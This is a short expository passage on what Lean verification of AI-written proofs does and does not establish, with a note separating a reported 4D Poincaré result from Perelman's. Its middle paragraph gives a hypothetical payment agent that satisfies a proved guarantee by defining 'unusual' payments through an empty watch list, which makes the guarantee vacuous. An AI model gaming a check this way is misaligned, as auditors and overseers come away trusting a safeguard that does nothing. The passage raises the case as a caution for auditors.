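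People still need to understand what the computer has checked. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture in December 2026, with the main result proved in Lean. Grigori Perelman proved the original Poincaré conjecture, which is a different question, in 2002 and 2003. Someone who missed the words "smooth four-dimensional" could think the new result had overturned Perelman's.

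Yin makes a related point about systems in which a language model also writes the statement to be proved. Lean confirms that the proof is valid, but not that the statement is the right one or covers every case. Suppose the payment agent proves the following in Lean:

> The system holds every unusual payment until someone has reviewed it.

The agent's code defines an "unusual" payment as one that goes to an account on a watch list, and the watch list is empty. No payment counts as unusual, so the statement is true and Lean accepts the proof. The auditor needs a plain account of what "unusual" means and how many of last month's payments counted as unusual, but doesn't need to read the proof.

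This method doesn't work for much of what auditors want to know. Yin argues that a check can rule out missing cases only if someone can formally define the property being checked, which is rarely possible for questions such as whether a medical diagnosis is right. An agent could prove that its code holds certain payments, but not that those are the payments the company should worry about.
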